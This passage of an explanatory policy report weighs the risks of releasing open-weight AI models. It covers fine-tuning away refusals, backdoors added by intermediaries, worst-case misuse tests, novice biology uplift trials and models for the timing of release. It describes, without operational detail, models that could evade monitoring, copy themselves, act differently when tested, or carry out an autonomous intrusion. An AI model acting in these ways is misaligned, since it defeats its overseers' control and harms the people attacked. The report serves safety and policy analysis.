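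AISI did not compare K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview in this test. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that Mythos 5 improved modestly on its predecessor's scores in hacking benchmarks, so a model that matches Mythos 5 probably at least matches Mythos Preview. An open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview had therefore very likely appeared by 4 November, seven months after April, and perhaps by the end of August. Both dates fit AISI's range. The shortest lags for general ability gave too early a date, and the private benchmarks gave one that was too late. The lag for Mythos 5 was about five months.

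### The further delay before a model fits at home

An open-weight model that matches a closed one may still need a rented cluster, as K3 does. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best closed models by up to a year. That delay includes the wait for any open-weight equivalent, which averaged three months in that period, so developers needed up to nine more months to fit the same ability into a model for home computers.

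A home version of Mythos Preview would arrive in April 2027, counting a year from April 2026, or between late May and early August 2027, counting nine months from the open-weight equivalents. Both estimates may be too early for an agent that can attack a whole network, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

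## What changes in risk once weights are public

A closed model and an open-weight model carry different risks even if their test scores are identical. Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall the model, see how people use it or run filters around it. People can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model and share the altered copy.

### No recall and no monitoring

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published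 a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

Released weights stay available while harnesses improve and hardware gets cheaper, so attackers may eventually get more out of a model than its developer could on release day. Defences also improve, and newer models usually make an old one less attractive, but the developer has to judge all this before release.

The provider of a closed model can look for suspicious patterns in its logs, suspend accounts and trace a harmful output to a customer. Once the weights are public, the provider can do none of this for copies running on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues add that labelling becomes less reliable. A provider can put hidden marks in generated images or text so that platforms recognise them as AI-made, but someone running their own copy can leave the marks out. The lack of monitoring also protects the privacy of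 legitimate users, such as a hospital that does not want to send patient records to another company.

### Filters and trained-in refusals

A developer can publish the filters from its own service along with the weights. The filters help well-meaning users avoid accidents, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

Refusals that the developer trained into the model do come with the weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures describe the model as released, and a determined user can change it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) showed that after some further training, OpenAI's gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and was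 about as capable as before.

People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the provider can fix the weakness for everyone and ban the account. Research cited by Tse and colleagues also found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models than in smaller ones.

Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so a clinic that adapts a model to its medical notes may make it less safe without noticing.

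### Who gains, and why one altered copy is enough

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. The last column of this table is inferred from the cost of running and training models.

| Tier | What they can do | What public weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software and use bypass tools made by others | Little, until someone publishes an altered copy |
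| Skilled developers | Alter a model on a single machine with public tools | Small and medium-sized models they can change without permission |
| Professional teams | Retrain whole models and build agents around them | Large models they could not have trained themselves |
| Well-resourced actors | Work with money, data and computers comparable to a developer's | Saved time, since they could train or perhaps steal a similar model |

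Professional teams probably gain most directly. They have the skill to make full use of a frontier model, but usually not the tens of millions of dollars needed to train one. A release may give a well-resourced state earlier access to capabilities it would have had anyway.

The tiers are not separate in practice, because a professional team only has to remove a model's safeguards once. If it posts the result, ordinary users can download a model they could not have altered themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled. A developer therefore cannot assume that a safeguard will stop ordinary users just because they cannot remove it themselves.

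A model's size still limits who can run an altered copy. An altered Kimi K3 needs the same expensive cluster as the original, so most people could use it only through someone who hosts it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), deleting altered copies from websites creates a significant barrier for many casual users, even though other copies remain. But the sites first have to find the offending models, and Casper and colleagues note that even Hugging Face can struggle to do so reliably because it hosts so many.

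Altered copies can also harm the people who download them. An open-weight model may pass through several people or organisations in different countries before it reaches a user, and any of them could add a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour triggered only by a particular input. If the backdoor causes damage, it may be unclear who is responsible. Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack, since attackers can study an open model in detail to find flaws that similar closed models share.

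### Marginal risk and how it adds up

None of this shows that a particular release is dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that what matters is marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains this as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. If a new model gives the same help as a search engine, or as another model that anyone can download, releasing it adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming. By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness this way.

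How much risk a release adds depends on what attackers can already get. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker might get out of o3 by evading its safeguards. If those safeguards stop some attackers, o3 is less available than the comparison assumes, so the comparison understates the risk that gpt-oss adds. Comparing a release only with other open-weight models avoids this problem but creates another.

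Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. Suppose each new record-setting open-weight model makes some attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the best one before it. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. By June 2026, 23 open-weight models had set a new open record on the Artificial Analysis index, and after 23 such steps the attack would be about three times as likely to succeed. Because each release also raises the baseline for the next, a rule based only on marginal risk would allow every one of them.

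Marginal risk still correctly describes what one developer can change by holding back one model. But it is a poor guide to how much danger society has accepted over several years, because measuring that requires a comparison with a fixed level. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues, who relied on marginal risk to support the release of gpt-oss, also warned developers to consider absolute risk.

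### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train an equally good model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

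Under OpenAI's risk policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the company's other biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

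Training for hacking achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by an amount that could be due to chance, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could take over any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which a little extra training on hacking did not fix.

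According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so its test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. But OpenAI also used little training data and simple harnesses, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The results are also weak evidence about newer models. By November 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro could take over a whole simulated company network in some attempts, though on a different set of networks.

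Few developers test their models this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four criteria for evaluations suited to open weights and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. The researchers attribute this to evaluation practices largely designed for closed models. The other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous, but their developers gave outsiders less evidence about what happens once people alter the models.

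### How much AI helps novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI would help someone carry out dangerous work by hand, which test scores cannot show. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody received instructions or human help.

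Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but cannot distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

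All the models in the trial were closed, but the researchers had the providers' safety classifiers switched off, so using them was closer to using an open-weight model than an ordinary hosted one. Even if open-weight models lag closed ones by about ten months, the longest estimate, they had matched the general ability of the trial's models by mid-2026. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much open-weight models could help a novice by then.

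Newer models may help more, particularly with the computer-based tasks that went wrong in the trial. Models often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and participants found YouTube videos more helpful than any single model. Models from the same period already helped a great deal with purely digital tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed people with only the internet, and even experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts the novices' accuracy at 4.16 times that of the internet-only group, and reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues saw, but a novice still has to do the work by hand.

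Other trials also suggest the benefit is growing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial with 30 experts that found no significant benefit from Claude 3, a 2024 model, and another that reported a 2.53-fold benefit from its successor, Claude Opus 4. Differences in the tasks could explain part of that rise.

These studies take too long to guide most releases. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, by which time developers had released stronger models. METR (2026) observes that such in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. The trial also tested only novices. People with laboratory training might benefit less, because they need less help, or more, because they can recognise wrong answers and use good ones.

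### Documented misuse

The clearest documented harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite open-weight language models that people had fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Most of this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

The strongest public evidence on hacking from 2026, such as the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI demonstrated with GLM-5.3, shows what open-weight models can do but not how criminals have used them. A lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence of safety. Much of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from AI companies' own security reports, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a company can best investigate customers whose activity it can see. If attackers moved from hosted models to downloaded ones, reported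 cases could fall while attacks rose. There is established evidence of serious harm from open image models, but the scale of misuse of open language models is still unknown.

### Protections that might last

To last, a safeguard must survive further training by the most capable person willing to share the result. Tse and colleagues consider how durable a model's safeguards are likely to be when they assign the model to one of three release zones.

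Some researchers train models so that removing their refusals takes much more work, ideally nearly as much as training the model again. Other researchers have repeatedly broken such methods with little effort. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make this burdensome. The added work helps most if it deters everyone with the necessary skill, because one person who succeeds can post the altered model on a public website.

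Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. A model that never learned how to do something has no hidden ability for an attacker to bring back. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. In one study cited by Casper and colleagues, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

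Filtering training data works best when it removes most of the text about an entire technical field, and works poorly for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it, so this result is better evidence about OpenAI's version of filtering than about filtering in general.

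Filtering training data is harder for hacking, because defenders need nearly the same knowledge as attackers and much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot reportedly removed hacking data. A filtered model can also use dangerous information from a search tool or a user. Filtering can still help in biology, because an attacker has to find reliable information and recognise it, which a novice may be unable to do.

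Modular training tries to preserve the knowledge by directing what the model learns about selected subjects into a separate part of the network during pretraining. The developer can then publish the weights without that part, and could keep the complete model for vetted users such as vaccine researchers. If the separation works, the public version contains no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. But Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale. In a very large model, related knowledge may spread into the published parts, and an attacker with enough data could train the missing skill back in.

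Tse and colleagues also mention encrypted weights that run only after authorised decryption. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model.

### Whether openness worsens loss of control

The risks so far involve people who misuse a model or damage it by accident, but in loss of control the danger comes from the model itself. Tse and colleagues leave this risk off their list of those that open release makes worse, and there are reasonable grounds for doing so. A badly behaved closed model can also escape its operators' control, and the most capable models, which are presumably the most dangerous in this way, are closed. Some research into what happens inside models also requires access to their weights, so open release may help outsiders find and correct dangerous tendencies.

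Others take the possibility of losing control of a model more seriously. Reflection AI included loss of control in Beam's safety evaluations, alongside biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, and DeepSeek also tests for it. Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, possibly including an ability to evade monitoring, and that the developer cannot correct every copy.

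Tse and colleagues accept much of this reasoning but classify the problem differently. They list as an accident risk the spread of shared flaws, such as the ability to game monitoring, from one base model to many applications. Part of the disagreement is therefore about classification. The rest is about whether having many independent operators, some of them careless, makes a model more likely to escape control, and there is very little evidence on that.

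OpenAI's 2025 worst-case test of gpt-oss also left out self-improvement, the skill closest to building advanced AI from open-source parts. OpenAI's risk policy tracks self-improvement alongside biology and hacking, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it because gpt-oss was far from dangerous at it and a little fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. Open-weight models have since become much better at AI research, so that reason may not hold for the next release.

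## What a delay before release buys, and for whom

A developer cannot recall published weights, but it can choose when to publish them. The case for waiting has four premises:

1. A dangerous capability that one developer reaches will eventually spread to people who would misuse it.
2. Defences take time to build and install.
3. Defenders will use the time that a delay gives them.
4. Attackers cannot get a comparable capability elsewhere in the meantime.

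A delay before release helps most when a capability is certain to spread but will take longer to reach attackers than defenders need to prepare. If capabilities spread very quickly, attackers will soon find a substitute, such as a rival's release, and the delay will protect nobody. If capabilities hardly spread at all, defenders don't need to hurry.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and argues that permanent restriction would fail. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A government can keep track of who might build the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep a particular capability away from terrorists, it would have to watch more and more people with smaller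 and smaller computers.

Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect because of traces in the soil. Real bombs are easier to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that their dependence on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, made limits on their spread somewhat enforceable, though those limits still took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

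Toner therefore proposes making the most of what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and software firms could build the newest models into defensive tools. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a non-expert's examples, and several require no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper, had already recommended such measures alongside restrictions on what models can do.

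Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer by making it end later. Forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier also lengthens it, because the buffer then starts sooner. Earlier forecasts require nothing of open-weight developers, and they help even if no developer agrees to wait.

Toner is not confident that buffers will be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doubts society will adapt in time. She also leaves the risk that AI systems themselves take over out of her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than they are.

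Open release can itself speed up adaptation, since it gives defenders the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the net effect depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain access to better models. A model too dangerous to release one year could therefore be acceptable the next, provided somebody has built the defences in the meantime.

### The analogy with software flaws

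Computer security already has a customary delay. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details later, typically after 90 days. In the standard economic model of this practice, the best deadline gives the maker enough time to write a fix but still pressures it to hurry.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must be able to fix it before someone else finds it, and attackers must need a while to work out the flaw from the published fix. AI weakens all three. Many people can now find the same flaw with little effort, and turning a fix into an attack now takes hours rather than days or weeks.

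Landolt and colleagues therefore apply the idea of a head start to AI models. In their game, a laboratory decides when attackers and defenders each get a new model. The attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, so its expected length is one week divided by that chance. Their estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor in the game, Claude Mythos Preview, give these times for a single flaw:

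| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it doubles the attacker's lead from a week and a half to three weeks. The patch is ready before the attack only if defenders get the model early. Even then, defenders lead by just a week and a half, and users take another nine weeks to install the patch everywhere, so early access reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

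For a case with two flaws, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the laboratory should give defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else. Attacks would then be about a fifth less frequent than under an immediate public release. The best window depends on their assumptions. It is 12 weeks with one flaw, and a higher assumed cost of delay also shortens it. The weekly chances are also uncertain, because five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated them from benchmark results.

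A larger problem for the case for pacing is that attackers in this game cannot get the new model until the laboratory releases it. They never steal it, distil it or download an equivalent from another developer.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey adds those other routes. Defenders receive the model at once and need a random amount of time to put protection in place, averaging 1/μ years. Adversaries look for a substitute and need 1/λ years on average. The public release comes after τ years. The delay succeeds if the defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the release:

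P(success) = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the release date.

Commey's illustrative rate for defenders is μ = 2.5 a year, which means they need just under five months on average. Suppose adversaries need four months on average, in line with the shorter estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, so λ = 3. With a four-month delay, τ = 1/3. The first factor is 2.5/5.5 = 0.45 and the second is 1 − e^(−5.5/3) = 0.84, which gives a 0.38 chance of success. A longer delay can't raise the chance above 0.45, because adversaries finish first in more than half of these races.

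The same formula shows which improvements help most:

| Case | Chance of success | Ceiling with an unlimited delay |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month delay, as above | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Eight-month delay | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Four-month delay, adversaries half as fast | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Four-month delay, defenders twice as fast | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Defenders gain little from a delay twice as long but a great deal from working twice as fast. Money spent on testing and installing patches may therefore improve safety more than extra months of waiting would.

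The delay is still useful at a chance of 0.38. If many organisations are racing the same adversary, on average 38% of them would be protected in time. The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it treats adversaries as equally likely to find a substitute on any day, including the first. If everyone knew that a rival would publish an equivalent model in exactly four months, and adversaries had no other source, defenders would have a 0.57 chance of finishing first.

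Whether a delay works also depends on what other developers do. Moonshot released the weights of its similarly capable Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks after Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3. If only Z.ai had held back, attackers would have waited at most about ten weeks for a similarly capable model. A longer delay would have required both companies to agree.

### Whom a delay holds back

People differ in how easily they can find substitutes. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. Defenders vary too, and many are small organisations or volunteers who maintain software. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than these defenders do, restricting a model gives the adversaries an advantage.

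The size of this effect depends on the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years, which is e^(−λt). Adversaries who need four months on average have a 5 per cent chance of still lacking one after a year. For ordinary defenders, who Commey assumes need about 17 months, the chance is 50 per cent. Opportunists may never find one. Withholding a model for a year would therefore barely hinder the most capable attackers by the end of that year, while leaving half the defenders without an equivalent. The clearest benefit of the delay would be keeping the model from most casual attackers.

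An incident in July 2026 showed how restrictions can hold back defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and needed help with a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. No credentials or other sensitive data left the company during this analysis.

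GLM-5.2 had come out only the month before. If Z.ai had delayed it by two months, the investigators would have had to use an older open-weight model, unless they were among the defenders with early access. Organisations rarely know in advance that they will need early access.

The incident is a single case and gives only limited support to the argument for open weights. Hugging Face said it was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Commey points out that nobody ran the same investigation with other models, so GLM-5.2's contribution is unknown. OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased research models as the main driver of the intrusion, so delaying open-weight releases would not have prevented it. Some remedies also don't require public release. A provider could lift its safeguards for identified emergency responders, or an organisation could keep a vetted model on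 its own machines.

### Four release policies compared

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on more than who wins the race. Commey compares four policies by adding up the benefits of access, such as privacy and competition, and subtracting the harm from attacks, casual misuse and being unable to recall weights. In this comparison, sophisticated adversaries can remove a model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunists.

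Under Commey's starting assumptions, giving defenders the AI model first scores highest, at −1.07, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.11. Permanent controlled access scores −1.46 and release with minimal restrictions −1.96. The best-scoring delay is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allows. Commey also assumes that adversaries take more than a year on average to find a substitute, which is slow by the standards of 2026.

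Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy came out best, first with moderate ranges for the inputs and then with wider ones:

| Policy | Best in, moderate ranges | Best in, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then public release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Permanent controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
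| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on that choice. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in four times that share when they are wide. Many results are also close. The defender-first policy is best in 642 combinations, but its margin is negligible in 118 of them.

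The comparison is more useful for showing which facts matter. Within the moderate ranges, controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of cases when casual misuse is lowest and 38.2 per cent when it is highest. The share of cases in which immediate release with safeguards is best rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent as the benefit of having many independent defenders grows. How quickly adversaries find substitutes has a smaller effect, though it dominates public debate. As they get faster, the share of cases in which controlled access is best falls from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent.

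Nobody has measured most of these inputs. Researchers know roughly how far open-weight models trail closed ones on tests, but not how long criminals or small defenders take to obtain a usable substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, or how many people would attack only if a model were free to download. Commey wants developers to tie early access to results, such as tested patches and protected systems. Without records of these results, outsiders cannot tell whether early access protected anyone.

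The developer's preference is a poor guide too. A company that sells hosted access earns money by keeping a model closed, whether or not defenders use the time. One that wants its model to become the industry standard gains from releasing it early, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

### Hacking and biology

A short delay works best for software, because its maker can send a fix to millions of machines. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model. That was about ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6.

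Fixes still take weeks to reach users, and attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) demonstrates such attacks on Firefox using GLM-5.3. If early access leads defenders to publish hundreds of fixes, they also have to distribute those fixes faster.

The months between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August were a partial test of whether a head start matters. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. Lambert had reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and had been downloadable for over a month with little visible effect. A rush of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which people named "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the claim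 but is nervous about it, and now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software.

October's events have more than one possible explanation. We would expect reported flaws to rise if defenders were using AI to find and fix them, and the rise does not show which models attackers used. Defenders had also had access to Mythos Preview for several months by then. If its weights had been public in April, attackers would have had the same model before Mozilla and others finished their repairs, so a calm September does not show that the head start was unnecessary.

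Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He gave Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme, as an example of such a defence. He rejected the view, set out in an open letter from technology companies, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban on open weights.

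If defences take three years on average and adversaries still need four months to find a substitute, Commey's formula gives a four-month delay a 7 per cent chance of success, and even an unlimited one only 10 per cent. A short delay would therefore achieve little against biological attacks unless it covered every comparable model or governments had begun preparing years earlier. Some defences are quicker than vaccines, though. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could check their customers and orders more strictly.

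In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander doubts that campaigning for early limits is worth the political downsides. He expects governments to do little until a disaster happens, but thinks even a small one would lead them to do a great deal. He predicts that criminal hacking would cause billions of dollars of damage and prompt governments to act. AI would also make biological attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a minor attack would probably serve as a warning. Alexander admits that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so the minor attack might never come.

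Waiting for a warning is also risky because a government that bans open-weight releases after an attack can stop the next model, but can't remove the one used in the attack from people's computers. Waiting is reasonable only if the models already public by then could not cause the larger disaster.

### Greenblatt's case for tolerating some dangerous releases

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt weighs deaths from misuse against the risk of an AI takeover. The essay followed the 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

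Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had it. Most of these deaths come from an added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. A chance of 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires about three times that chance or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

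Despite this toll, Greenblatt thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm. They let researchers outside AI companies study and retrain capable models, which helps work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights would have to reduce that expected toll by only one part in 16,000 each year to offset 100,000 deaths.

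With stakes that large, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open weights lower the risk of takeover or raise it. Greenblatt acknowledges that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which is probably harmful. If that harm even slightly outweighed the benefit to safety research, the same arithmetic would count heavily against release. Greenblatt gives reasons for expecting a net benefit but does not calculate it.

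Greenblatt therefore advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign for these releases, which would be "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. Greenblatt also advises against campaigning to stop them, since that would use up goodwill and stopping them might be a mistake. Instead, they should press companies to keep their safety promises, remove virology from training data and support stricter DNA screening. Greenblatt guesses that imperfect measures such as data filtering might cut the risk from open-weight models to a half or a third. The case for open release would also be much weaker if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

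Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful at higher levels of capability. The warning signs are models that speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of perhaps 1.5, that can copy themselves and survive without human help, or that significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons. By late 2026, open-weight models could direct AI experiments nearly as well as leading human experts, though they used more chip time. Nobody has shown whether this amounts to a 1.5-fold speed-up, but it is far more plausible now than when Greenblatt wrote.

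### MIRI's stricter position

In a submission to the US government, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, argued that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. MIRI thought that the models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk, but wanted to set a precedent for later ones.

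MIRI's main argument is that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out. Better prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning may bring out abilities that testers missed, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A developer that misjudges an open-weight model cannot withdraw it. On this view, a delay is useful for running more tests, but when it ends the developer still has to show that the model is safe before releasing it.

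MIRI agrees with Greenblatt that open weights help outside safety researchers. It proposed that the government pay to give these researchers supervised access to the internals of powerful models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such access will exist. Greenblatt was writing about a world in which companies offered too little.

MIRI has since concluded that control has to begin before anyone has weights to release. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They reject early access for defenders as an answer to the risk of takeover because they believe nobody yet knows how to align such systems, so defenders could not prepare a defence in a few months.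 They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²². That limit would rule out Marin's 535-billion-parameter model and any new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, would fall below the limit but would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into distributed training and into methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed for training, since either could let people build dangerous models without the large data centres that inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

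## What delaying open releases costs

People who cannot download a new model have to rent it from its developer, keep using an older one or find another supplier. Opponents of pacing argue that this concentrates power over AI, raises prices, holds back safety research, weakens privacy and national independence, and drives users to less careful developers. Many of them made these arguments in July 2026 against possible US bans on Chinese open-weight models. A delay of a few months is much milder than a ban, and would hardly cause some of the harms that a ban would.

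### The dispute of July 2026

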